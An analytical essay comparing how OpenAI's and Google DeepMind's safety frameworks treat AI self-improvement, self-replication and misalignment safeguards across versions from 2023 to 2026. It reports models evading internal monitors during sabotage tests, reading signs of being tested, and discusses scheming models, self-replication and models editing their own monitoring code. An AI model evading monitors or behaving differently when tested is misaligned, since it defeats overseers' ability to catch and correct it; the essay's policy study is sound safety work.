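OpenAI split up its model autonomy category on 15 April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It made AI research a separate category called AI self-improvement, with duties at two thresholds. It moved self-replication and long-range autonomy to a list of subjects for further study. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction.

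OpenAI also loosened several duties on AI research. In 2023 it could release only models that scored Medium or below after mitigations. In 2025 the only duty it listed for models rated High in self-improvement was better security.

### Tracked and research categories

OpenAI now has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It measures these abilities for every deployment the framework covers and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. For its five "Research Categories", it promises only to study the threats, develop better tests and publish summaries "where feasible". These are the two former parts of model autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

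The framework lists a "potential response" for each research category. For autonomous replication and adaptation, the response is to convert it into a tracked category. So if OpenAI found that a model could earn money and copy itself across the internet, the listed response would be to change the framework. Under the 2023 version, the same finding would have made the model Critical, and OpenAI would have had to bring it down to High before improving it further.

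Zvi wanted OpenAI to keep tracking replication. He suggested reusing the 2023 definition as the Critical level and defining High as the same ability with more human instruction. He also noted that one part of the old Critical level, a model's ability to copy its own weights out past OpenAI's security, would probably still count under cybersecurity.

### Do the five criteria support the split?

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework. They support tracking self-replication about as well as they support tracking self-improvement:

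| Criterion | AI self-improvement | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a causal path to severe harm | Yes, through the later models it produces | Yes, and OpenAI treated it as Critical in 2023 |
| Measurable: tests closely track the potential for harm | Partly, through coding and machine learning tasks | Partly, through tasks such as setting up a model on a server |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Indirectly | Yes, by OpenAI's definition of the category |
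| Net new: impossible with the tools of 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Only if people lose control of the result | Likely once copies have spread |

OpenAI says self-improvement is a distinct, plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable" risk, because AI capabilities could accelerate in a way that is hard to track. It adds that its tests for self-improvement differ from those for the other two abilities, whose threat models are "not yet sufficiently mature".

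These are good reasons to separate the abilities, since you can test whether a model trains other models well without learning whether it can pay for a server. They are weaker reasons to demote replication, because maturity isn't one of the five criteria. OpenAI had been testing for replication since at least August 2024, which counts against the reading that it couldn't measure it. Zvi also pointed to RepliBench, a new benchmark for autonomous replication, as evidence that models were already close to being able to replicate.

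The tests for self-improvement were not obviously more mature. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, described the tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations". Less than three months earlier, o3-mini had scored 0% on OpenAI's most relevant test of AI research, and that score was unreliable.

The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is the one that most clearly favours replication over self-improvement. OpenAI can switch off a model that does research on the company's machines, and its duty to halt development at Critical depends on being able to do so. Shutting down copies that rent their own servers in several countries would be much harder. Harm from self-improvement becomes irremediable only if the acceleration goes unnoticed for too long or produces a model that people can't control.

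### An assistant for every researcher

A model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. The advantage of a fixed baseline is that OpenAI can't raise the bar as its staff get used to AI help. But this baseline excludes any help models were already giving in 2024. Zvi thought a 2021 baseline would have put OpenAI very close to the threshold when it published the framework.

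In 2023 OpenAI defined High by what a model could do, such as writing an unusually ambitious pull request, which testers could check before anyone used the model. The new definition is based on the model's effect on the whole research staff. OpenAI can observe that effect directly only after the staff have used the model for a while, by which time the model's security should already be in place. Until then, OpenAI has to rely on tests of single tasks and on judgement.

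The wording also allows a model to reach High without being able to do an engineer's job because, as Zvi points out, its help only has to add up to that of an assistant. He guessed this would mean a speed-up of 50% to 100%. If he is right, the median productivity gain of 100% reported by staff using Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's 2026 survey would have met OpenAI's threshold.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, thought OpenAI had put the threshold in about the right place. He wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that models below that threshold "aren't scary in this category".

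The duty at High covers only part of OpenAI's reason for having the threshold. OpenAI explains that it will need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches Critical, and must have made "significant progress" on all of them by High. But it made only the security part a duty, so it could reach High with no progress on safety research and still comply with the entry.

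### A generation in four weeks

OpenAI describes the Critical level as recursive self-improvement, or "fully automated AI R&D". The leading indicator is a superhuman research scientist agent, and the lagging indicator is a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

A leading indicator changes before the event it is meant to warn about, while a lagging indicator changes afterwards. A test that showed superhuman research ability could warn OpenAI before it started using the model. The lagging indicator can't, because it changes only after research has sped up.

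OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation and four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. OpenAI doesn't define "several months". Three months at the faster pace would contain about three generations (13 weeks ÷ 4), or 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. Six months would contain six or seven generations, or two and a half years of progress. Zvi also counted three generations, but expected at least four because each new model would help build the next. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a later critique, estimates that about three years of progress could accumulate before the threshold is met.

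If OpenAI saw only the lagging indicator, it would halt development of a model several generations more capable than the one that caused the acceleration. It would have built the models in between under the duties for High, which for self-improvement require only security controls and don't address the models' goals. One of those models might already have tampered with its successors.

This could happen even with careful testing. Thousands of competent research agents, directed by good human researchers, might speed up progress fivefold even if none of them was superhuman. OpenAI also doesn't say which test would show that an agent was superhuman.

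In 2023, a model could reach Critical by doing AI research fully autonomously, even if it was no better than human researchers. OpenAI kept the words "fully automated" in 2025 but defined them by two much higher standards. A model that fully automated research at an ordinary human level and tripled the 2024 pace of progress for a year would meet neither standard. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, doubling the overall pace of progress would have been enough to reach the higher threshold.

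The later critique also objects that OpenAI certifies its own results and never defines a "generational improvement". It proposes halting development when a model's 50% time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. The 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Outsiders could check this threshold more easily, and it would give a warning before months of acceleration had passed. But someone would have to collect enough two-month tasks, and find out how long they take people, before models could do them.

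### The duties of 2023 and 2025 compared

| Duty on AI research | December 2023 | April 2025 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security at High | Harden security, with measures OpenAI "might require" | A list of practices OpenAI "will require" | Tightened |
| External release at High | Only if the model scores Medium or below after mitigation | No safeguard listed beyond security | Loosened |
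| Use inside OpenAI at High | No limit | No limit listed, though long-range autonomy may add one | Possible addition |
| Development at Critical | Only if the model scores High or below after mitigation | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | Tightened, with an uncertain end |
| Evidence on alignment at Critical | "Dependable evidence" that the model won't start critical-level tasks uninstructed | Not yet specified | Dropped |
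| Self-replication | Critical | Further study | Dropped |

The security practices include strict limits on access, multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock incident response, independent audits, and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. These are more concrete than the 2023 text, but OpenAI refers only to "external and internal adversaries" and doesn't say whether its security should stop a criminal gang, a rival or a state. Stein-Perlman wrote that nobody can evaluate a level of security from principles like these, and wanted OpenAI to name the attackers it planned to withstand, as Anthropic does.

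Zvi called the new approach to external release a "rather large retreat" from the commitments, but thought it made no functional difference, since OpenAI had always planned to use safeguards to make a High model safe enough to release. That is true of weapons, where OpenAI still requires safeguards against misuse before release, but not of self-improvement. Under the 2023 rule, the version OpenAI sold could score no higher than Medium on AI research. Under the 2025 entry, once OpenAI's security meets the High standard, it can sell anyone, including other AI developers, a model that does a research engineer's work. OpenAI must still show in general terms that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk, but the only such risk it describes at High is that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate.

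OpenAI's reason for abandoning post-mitigation scores is sound. It called the old method of rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed", and Stein-Perlman agreed. A model may refuse a tester's plain request and still comply with a user's clever prompt. OpenAI also clarified that it can reduce risk without reducing capability, which resolves the 2023 problem of how to lower the score of a model that is useful for AI research. But OpenAI made a mistake in removing the limit for AI research without replacing it with another safeguard.

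At Critical, OpenAI must now "halt further development", with no exception for work that makes the model safer. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards and security controls. A separate clause requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so writing down a standard shouldn't be enough to restart. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, and could do so during the halt.

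### When would OpenAI have to check a model's goals?

If a model reaches High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment before deploying it internally at large scale. OpenAI reasons that a model with both hacking skills and long-range autonomy could get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, which would undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

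Much the same argument applies to a model that does AI research, which may not need to break into the monitoring system if its job includes editing that system's code. Stein-Perlman tentatively favored requiring the same safeguards for internal use of such models, and Zvi asked why OpenAI would exempt a model rated High in self-improvement. OpenAI gave no reason in the framework.

The entry on long-range autonomy may partly close the gap. Its "potential response" is to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any tracked category, which includes self-improvement. On the most natural reading, the model must have long-range autonomy as well:

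| Model | What OpenAI's tables call for |
|---|---|
| High in self-improvement, without long-range autonomy | Security controls |
| High in self-improvement, with long-range autonomy | Security controls, and potentially a misalignment report |
| High in cybersecurity | Security controls, safeguards against misuse for external release, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
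| Long-range autonomy, but below High in every tracked category | No safeguards |

Read literally, the response could also mean that any model at High needs the report. In practice the two readings differ little, because OpenAI accepts "lack of autonomous capability" as an argument that a model is safe. The report for a model without long-range autonomy could be little more than test results showing that the model lacks it.

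A model that works like a mid-career engineer would very probably have long-range autonomy, since such engineers often work for days without instructions. The report would then be due for most models that reach High in self-improvement. But OpenAI listed the report only as a potential response, set no score for long-range autonomy and didn't promise to test every model for it. Stein-Perlman concluded that only cybersecurity clearly triggers safeguards against misalignment, which is correct under the 2025 wording.

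In the report, OpenAI can rely on one or more of five claims: the model can't act autonomously, it has good values even in new situations, it follows instructions reliably, people and AI monitors would catch it misbehaving, or its access is too limited for it to do harm. The report wouldn't have to show that the model's goals are good, so a company could assume they are bad and still deploy the model behind strong monitoring. This is a reasonable option because nobody yet has a dependable way to read a model's goals.

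Stein-Perlman's main objection is that OpenAI doesn't say how strong the evidence must be. He also doubts that testing a model's behaviour could support the claims about values and instructions, because a scheming model might do something catastrophic so rarely that it never happens in a test. OpenAI anticipated part of this criticism in the framework, where it called its examples illustrative, said that many of the techniques needed more research, and suggested testing its monitors with agents that try to evade them.

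### Forecasts, testing intervals and the word "medium"

In 2023 the duties applied as soon as OpenAI forecast that a model would reach the relevant level. Forecasts still appear in three places in the 2025 text, with different force:

- If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI will "start to work on" the safeguards.
- If forecasts suggest a severe risk during development, OpenAI will pick a point in training at which to apply the framework.
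- If OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, the model requires additional safeguards during development.

A forecast that a model would reach High used to make stronger security compulsory, but now it only prompts OpenAI to start working on it. A forecast of Critical still creates a duty, so Stein-Perlman slightly overstates the change when he says that OpenAI hardly mentions forecasting. However, the halt applies only once a model reaches the Critical threshold. Zvi argued that a pause has to come before then. This matters most for self-improvement, because one of its two indicators appears only after a model has become Critical.

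OpenAI also replaced its promise to test whenever effective compute more than doubled with one to test before deployments that could plausibly reach a new threshold. These include releases of every frontier model and "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the frontier. Including internal agents is valuable because they are the models most likely to automate AI research. But a model can now improve a great deal during training before a test is due, unless a forecast prompts an earlier one. OpenAI wrote that reasoning methods can unlock new abilities without as much training as before. This may explain why it stopped counting compute, although effective compute is supposed to include improvements in methods.

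OpenAI did not mention the testing interval or the weaker forecasts in its change log. It wrote that it had removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2023 rule that made Medium the highest permissible score for release. Fortune (2025) noted the change and reported that safety experts were split over the new framework, and that several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

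### Ratings from o3 to GPT-6.2

For about nineteen months, OpenAI rated every model it released below High in self-improvement. It launched o3 and o4-mini under the new framework in April 2025 and found both below High in all three tracked categories.

| Model | Date | Self-improvement | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | Below High | High |
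| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Below High, by implication | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Below High | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | Critical |

In the system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI again used pull requests by its own staff and the Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. It added PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce published AI research, and OPQA, a set of questions based on problems from OpenAI's own work. GPT-5.2-Codex, the coding version of the model, also fell short of the High threshold.

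OpenAI says its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. It didn't publish these scores in the framework, and the Safety Advisory Group makes its finding by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so outsiders can't work out the finding from a test result. For GPT-5.5, they also had little independent evidence to compare it with. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only tracked category in that model's card for which no outside group had tested the model.

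OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treated all three new models as High in cybersecurity and biology but not in self-improvement. In August, OpenAI reached the same finding for the updated versions of Sol and Luna.

By then AI was doing a lot of work inside the company. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. In September OpenAI announced it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

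By quantity of work alone, each researcher already had the equivalent of three assistants. But that total counts an agent's workday even if a person has to throw the results away, and the High threshold is the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer. OpenAI may therefore have passed its goal of an intern-level agent while still falling short of High. The rating depends heavily on how much OpenAI thinks its agents' work is worth, which is hard to judge from outside.

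OpenAI first rated a released model High for self-improvement in November 2026. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 17 November, has separate sections on the tests for High and on further "informational" assessments of self-improvement. Its contents list a section on tests for Critical in biology, but none for self-improvement. In a passage from the card that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it has deployed externally at the High level, which leaves open whether a model used only inside the company reached that level earlier. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for "admitting this rather than dodging".

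The finding added few duties because GPT-6.2 Astra was rated Critical in cybersecurity, which already required stronger security than a High rating in self-improvement does. Anthropic had been in a similar position in 2025, when its weapons threshold triggered the security measures that its lower AI research threshold required.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against misalignment, even for internal deployment, because of the model's cyber capabilities and its "ability to act autonomously". OpenAI encrypted the model's checkpoints (saved versions of its weights), monitored all work in which the model used tools, and put staff on call to stop that work if necessary. New models also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and their use was then restricted for a period.

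These are the protections that critics had wanted for AI research. The gap in the self-improvement entry has mattered little so far, because OpenAI's models became dangerous at hacking before they became good enough at AI research to reach High. GPT-6.2 Sol is rated Critical in cybersecurity but below High in self-improvement. The protections still depend on the cybersecurity rating, so OpenAI could remove them from its automated researchers by loosening its cybersecurity obligations, without changing the self-improvement entry.

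OpenAI's 2026 findings also support Stein-Perlman's doubts about the evidence. GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. These results weaken the claims that monitoring would catch a misaligned model and that good behaviour in tests reflects good values. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is encouraging, but a model that behaves better when it detects a test would also draw fewer flags. Mowshowitz thought the extra monitoring and alignment checks for GPT-6.2 Astra were "not nothing", but didn't expect them to be enough when it mattered most.

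### The first Critical finding, and a framework under revision

No model has reached Critical in self-improvement, but GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity rating shows how OpenAI applies the duty to halt. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good answers, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), it used the time to harden its research environments. OpenAI also paused other work on models of this class until it met the new safeguard requirements.

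OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical, and OpenAI released it two days later. OpenAI had acted on a suspicion rather than waiting for proof, as Zvi had asked in 2025. But the halt was short and partial, and OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to continue.

A halt over self-improvement would be harder to sustain. At five times the 2024 pace, OpenAI would make ten weeks of ordinary progress, or half a generation, in two weeks. The model would also be doing the company's research, so OpenAI would lose much more than it would by delaying a product. It is already aiming for close to this level. Fortune reports that by March 2028 it wants an automated AI researcher that can set its own research questions. OpenAI would have to halt development only if that researcher proved superhuman or sped up progress fivefold for several months.

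In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it didn't do so for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way and that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. The breach happened earlier in 2026 and involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had only "expected" to update the text first, but this was the first time it applied its Critical duty, and it did so without a published standard for Critical safeguards.

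OpenAI has also published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which draws on frontier safety laws and covers severe risks from developing, using and releasing its models. In November, OpenAI was still rating models against its 2025 High and Critical thresholds, and it does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework.

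## Google DeepMind, 2024 to 2025: machine learning research levels across three versions

Google DeepMind was the first of the three developers to give AI research its own category. When it published its framework in May 2024, Anthropic had no threshold for AI research and OpenAI treated such research as one part of model autonomy. Over the next sixteen months, Google DeepMind redefined both its research thresholds twice, recommended a security level for each, and extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models. It also removed the figures that would have helped outsiders judge whether a model had reached the lower threshold.

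### The two research levels of May 2024

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had seven capability thresholds in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development, the company's term for AI research. Two of the seven concerned AI research:

- At level 1, a model could significantly accelerate AI research at a leading laboratory if staff used it widely, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. A model that sped up other research groups by a comparable amount also counted.
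- At level 2, a model could automate the whole AI research pipeline at a fraction of the cost of human labour, "potentially enabling hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities".

Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential growth. Something that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, while in the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling took a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, capabilities would in theory become infinite after two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). Shortages of chips and electricity would stop a real process long before that. OpenAI was describing the same kind of feedback when it wrote about an "intelligence explosion" five months earlier.

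In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) justified the separate category on the grounds that models good at AI research might help other dangerous abilities spread or lead to "rapid and unmanageable escalation" of AI capabilities. In the framework, the company defined the whole category as a risk of misuse. At level 1, it feared that malicious actors would use a mismanaged model to build leading systems of their own. It thought this would increase the potential for harm if models by then had abilities from the other categories, such as helping amateurs with bioweapons.

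Level 1 had two useful features that Google DeepMind had removed by September 2025. The word "could" meant that a model might reach the threshold before anyone had used it for research. The clause about other research groups covered a model that greatly helped a weaker laboratory, even if it was of little use to Google DeepMind. For example, a model might triple the pace of a group with few skilled engineers but make hardly any difference to a company with thousands.

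The autonomy category had a single threshold, which a model reached if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind therefore started with separate thresholds for self-replication and machine learning research.

### Safeguards without a threshold attached

Version 1.0 was weak on what would happen once a model reached a threshold. Google DeepMind described five levels of security, from ordinary industry practice up to hardware that keeps the weights away from almost all staff, which it compared to RAND's level 5. It also described four levels of deployment safeguards, from standard filters up to preventing all access to an ability, which it called an open research problem. But it didn't specify which level any of the seven thresholds required, leaving that for future work.

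For a model that could automate all AI research, Google DeepMind's framework therefore called only for "appropriate" safeguards. Its two highest deployment levels included measures that would have suited AI research well. The second-highest included automatic monitoring and logging of large-scale internal use, and the highest included "highly restricted and monitored internal use". Google DeepMind attached neither level to the research thresholds.

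Google DeepMind said it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests, if a model set off a warning before the safeguards were ready. Further tests can show that a first result was a false alarm, but they can't protect a model that really is close to the threshold. In the same sentence, the company said both options were meant to ensure that no model reached a threshold without appropriate security. On that reading, it could have chosen more tests over a pause only while the model was still short of the threshold.

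Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It would design the tests to give a warning while a model was still at least a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from a threshold. At the twelvefold yearly growth that Anthropic's estimates imply, a sixfold rise takes between eight and nine months. Because this buffer was the same size as the interval between tests, a model that just avoided the warning at one test could reach the threshold by the next, leaving no time to prepare. Anthropic's 2023 policy had the same sixfold buffer but set tests at every fourfold rise, which left some margin.

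*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urged readers to read all six pages of the framework and compare them with the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. On AI research, Google DeepMind had the clearest thresholds of the three companies and the vaguest duties. It called the framework exploratory and aimed to implement it by early 2025, well before it expected the risks to appear.

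### February 2025: uplift and full automation

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) renamed the two research thresholds "uplift level 1" and "autonomy level 1". The second name is confusing because the same version removed the autonomy category, whose only threshold had also been called "autonomy level 1". In September the company renamed the two research thresholds again, to "acceleration" and "automation".

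| Version | Speeding up AI research | Automating AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, e.g. 3x algorithmic progress, or help other groups comparably | Could automate the whole pipeline at a fraction of human labour costs |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "Can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, e.g. 2x, from 2020–2024 rates | Can automate the whole pipeline at a cost competitive with people who use AI tools |
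| 3.0 (September 2025) | "Has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially from "historical rates" | Can automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" focused on AI capabilities, at about comparable total cost |

The 3x and 2x figures measure different things, so the change is not necessarily a lower bar. The 3x figure refers to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, while the 2x figure refers to AI progress as a whole, which also depends on chips and spending. As with Anthropic's thresholds, doubling algorithmic progress would not double overall progress. The fixed baseline was a clear improvement because it gave outsiders a definite period to compare with, but Google DeepMind didn't say how it would measure AI progress in either period.

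The company relaxed one part of the cost condition for automation and tightened another. An AI system that did all the research for 90% of what people cost would not have met the earlier wording, "a fraction of human labor costs", but it would count as competitive under the new one. However, the comparison is now with people who have AI tools. If those tools let each researcher do twice as much for the same salary, the cost of a result falls by half, and a fully automated system must also halve its costs to remain competitive. The tools will often be earlier versions of the model under test, so each good model makes the condition slightly harder for the next one to meet.

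Google DeepMind gave no reason for any of these changes to the definitions. It wrote only that it had updated its thresholds and threat models since version 1.0, and that there was "significant room for improvement".

### Security for models that can do research

The company explained its new security levels much more fully. It recommended RAND's level 3 for the uplift threshold, level 4 (RAND's second highest) for full automation, and level 2 for every weapons and cybersecurity threshold. The AI research thresholds, which previously had no assigned safeguards, now had the strictest security in the framework.

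The reason, according to Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), is that society may struggle to manage and adapt to the pace of AI development if models that can accelerate or automate it spread uncontrollably. In the framework itself, the company added that someone who stole a fully automated researcher and had enough computing power could soon reach abilities far beyond any other threshold on its list, and that this could be "catastrophic" without an effective defence.

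Three months later, Anthropic argued almost the reverse when it played down the risk of theft at AI R&D-4 to justify narrowing its security standard. The thresholds differ, since Anthropic's was about replacing a junior researcher. But a model that can do that work is useful to a thief for the same reason as a model at Google DeepMind's uplift level, and I find Google DeepMind's account of the risk more convincing.

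However, Google DeepMind's commitment to these security levels is weaker than its argument for them. It "recommends" them as the minimum for the whole field and says they will do little good unless other developers adopt them too, a point it repeats in the entry for level 4. It also adopted RAND's security goals without RAND's lists of concrete measures, because it expected the measures to change as research advanced. Outsiders can still read in RAND's report which attackers level 3 or 4 should stop, which they can't learn from OpenAI's 2025 list of security practices.

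### What became of the autonomy threshold

Google DeepMind explained in a footnote why it had removed the autonomy category. Most of the "advanced risk" in that category was now covered by the section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. For the risk of people misusing a self-replicating model, the company's analysis suggested that RAND's security level 2 would be enough and that no extra deployment safeguards were necessary.

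The new section dealt with "deceptive alignment", which the company defined as the risk of an AI system deliberately undermining human control. It set two thresholds for "instrumental reasoning", a model's ability to work out which steps would serve a goal:

- At level 1, a model knows enough about its own situation, and is stealthy enough, that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control unless there are additional safeguards.
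- At level 2, the company can't rule this out even when it monitors the model's written reasoning.

For level 1, Google DeepMind proposed an automatic monitor that reads the model's reasoning in high-stakes uses. It had no safeguard yet for level 2 and called this future work. It also described two arguments that a developer could make in a safety case. The first is that the model can't seriously undermine human control. The second is that monitoring would catch any attempt to do so, and that developers have confirmed this with "control evaluations", in which testers try to get past the monitor as a hostile model would. The second argument has to hold even if the model is working against its developers.

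Testing for instrumental reasoning replaces only part of the old threshold. The test makes sense for a model that escapes from the company's servers against its developers' wishes and pays for its own hardware, because it would need stealth and an understanding of its situation. But a model that a criminal tells to earn money, rent servers and run more copies of itself needs no stealth towards its user, and it might be quite poor at deceiving a monitor. Version 1.0 set a threshold for the ability to do those tasks, while version 2.0 mentions the case only in the footnote and attaches no test or duty to it. Google DeepMind may be right that the danger from such misuse is modest, but it published only the conclusion of its analysis.

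Anthropic had already dropped its own self-replication trigger, and OpenAI demoted the subject two months later.

### Reviews for customers only

Version 2.0 replaced the four levels of deployment safeguards with a single procedure for every misuse threshold, including those for AI research. Google DeepMind develops safeguards and a safety case together, and a corporate governance body must approve the case before general release. Google DeepMind said it made the change because all critical capabilities warranted this thorough process. The change improved the framework's treatment of AI research by replacing a list of options with a definite duty.

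But the duty covered only "general availability" releases, which the company defined as public releases for production use without significant restrictions. Staff could therefore have used a model that automated all AI research without anyone having to approve a safety case. The company based the procedure on the second-highest deployment level from 2024 but left out that level's monitoring and logging of internal use, and gave no reason. The section on deceptive alignment did suggest monitoring in high-stakes uses, though.

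This follows from classifying AI research as a misuse risk. Protecting the weights and reviewing public releases makes sense if the danger is that outsiders will use the model to build other models, but it does little if the danger is that the developer's own research will go too fast. Google DeepMind seems to have known this, since it wrote under future work that models at these thresholds might call for measures "beyond security and deployment mitigations", so that safety work and social institutions could keep up with faster progress. No later version includes such measures.

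The company also loosened its rules on testing and pausing, without explaining either change. It dropped the sixfold and three-month testing intervals and wrote instead that it "intends" to test its most powerful models regularly. If a model sets off a warning and the available safeguards may not be enough, the response "may involve" a hold on deployment or development. In 2024, the company said it "would" either impose a hold or take other steps with the same aim.

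### September 2025: from "can" to "has been used"

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) changed the acceleration threshold in three ways. It deleted "can", so a model reaches the threshold only if it "has been used" to speed up AI development. It also removed the example of a twofold speed-up and replaced the rates of 2020 to 2024 with "historical rates".

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that most need strict governance, but they didn't mention these three edits. The edits made the threshold less precise, because it no longer has a number or a fixed period.

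The missing period matters because it can determine whether the same trend meets the twofold test. If AI progress gets 20% faster every year, after four years it is slightly more than twice as fast as at the start (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), which would meet the test against a fixed baseline. Compared with the average of the previous four years, it is only about one and a half times as fast, and that ratio stays the same however long the trend continues. Google DeepMind may still mean 2020 to 2024, but the wording allows either comparison. Anthropic dealt with the same problem in July 2026 by fixing its historical comparison to the time before AI contributed much.

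Deleting "can" makes the threshold depend on the effect a model has already had. For example, tests might show that a new Gemini model would double the pace of research if the whole company adopted it. Under the February 2025 version, that result would put the model at the threshold. Under the September 2025 version, the model would stay below the threshold until staff had used it and progress had sped up. Yet the reason for security level 3 is what a thief could do with the weights, which doesn't depend on whether Google has used the model.

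Google DeepMind makes a serious argument for the other side in a note on how it assesses these thresholds. Attackers may put far more effort than a company's testers into getting help with weapons out of a model, so those tests have to err on the side of caution. In AI research, Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does itself. If its own researchers, who have every incentive to work faster, don't get a large speed-up from a model, others probably won't either. Real work also provides better evidence than a test on short coding problems, which a model can pass without being much use in a laboratory.

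That argument works for laboratories of about the same strength, but less well for a state programme or a company two years behind, which might learn a great deal from a model with only the knowledge of Google's best researchers. Version 1.0 covered that case with its clause about other research groups, but Google DeepMind had already dropped the clause in February.

Two other provisions partly address the problem. The company sets an "alert threshold" to give a warning before a model reaches the actual threshold, and says it may base this on its own rate of progress. It also decides whether a model "has met or will meet" a threshold, so it could act on a forecast. The company does not specify in either provision how large a speed-up would count as a warning.

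### Which team is "any team"?

The automation threshold kept the word "can", so tests could still show that a model had reached the threshold before anyone used the model widely. Version 3.0 replaced "the AI R&D pipeline" with the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities". "Any team" could mean that the model must be able to replace every such team, or that being able to replace one is enough.

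The two readings could easily be met years apart. A small group that cleans training data might be fairly easy to automate, while the people who decide what the next model should look like would probably be automated last. The rationale supports the stricter reading, because Google DeepMind kept its warning that a model at this level could soon lead to abilities far beyond the other thresholds, and replacing one data-cleaning team wouldn't do that. But the company doesn't say which reading it intends.

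It also requires "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs", without saying what these include. A model that did a team's yearly work in a week, at three times the cost, would not clearly qualify. A company racing its competitors would gladly pay that much, and the model would be just as dangerous as a cheaper one. Anthropic's April 2026 wording is better because it counts a model whose cost is within a factor of five of its human staff's.

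### Safety cases for internal deployment

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind moved AI research out of the misuse section and into its own section. The most important addition is a requirement that covers internal deployment. If a model reaches either research threshold, the company may proceed with external releases and "large scale internal deployments" only after the appropriate governance function has judged the safety case adequate.

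Flynn and colleagues wrote that large-scale internal use can be dangerous in itself, because models at these thresholds might act in ways nobody directed and developers are likely to integrate them into the work of building and running AI. Version 2.0 had left this risk out of its reviews.

The safety case has to address both misuse and misalignment, and the company's examples of suitable safeguards fit an automated researcher:

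- limits on what the model can do and reach
- monitoring, with a way to escalate problems
- audits
- alignment training

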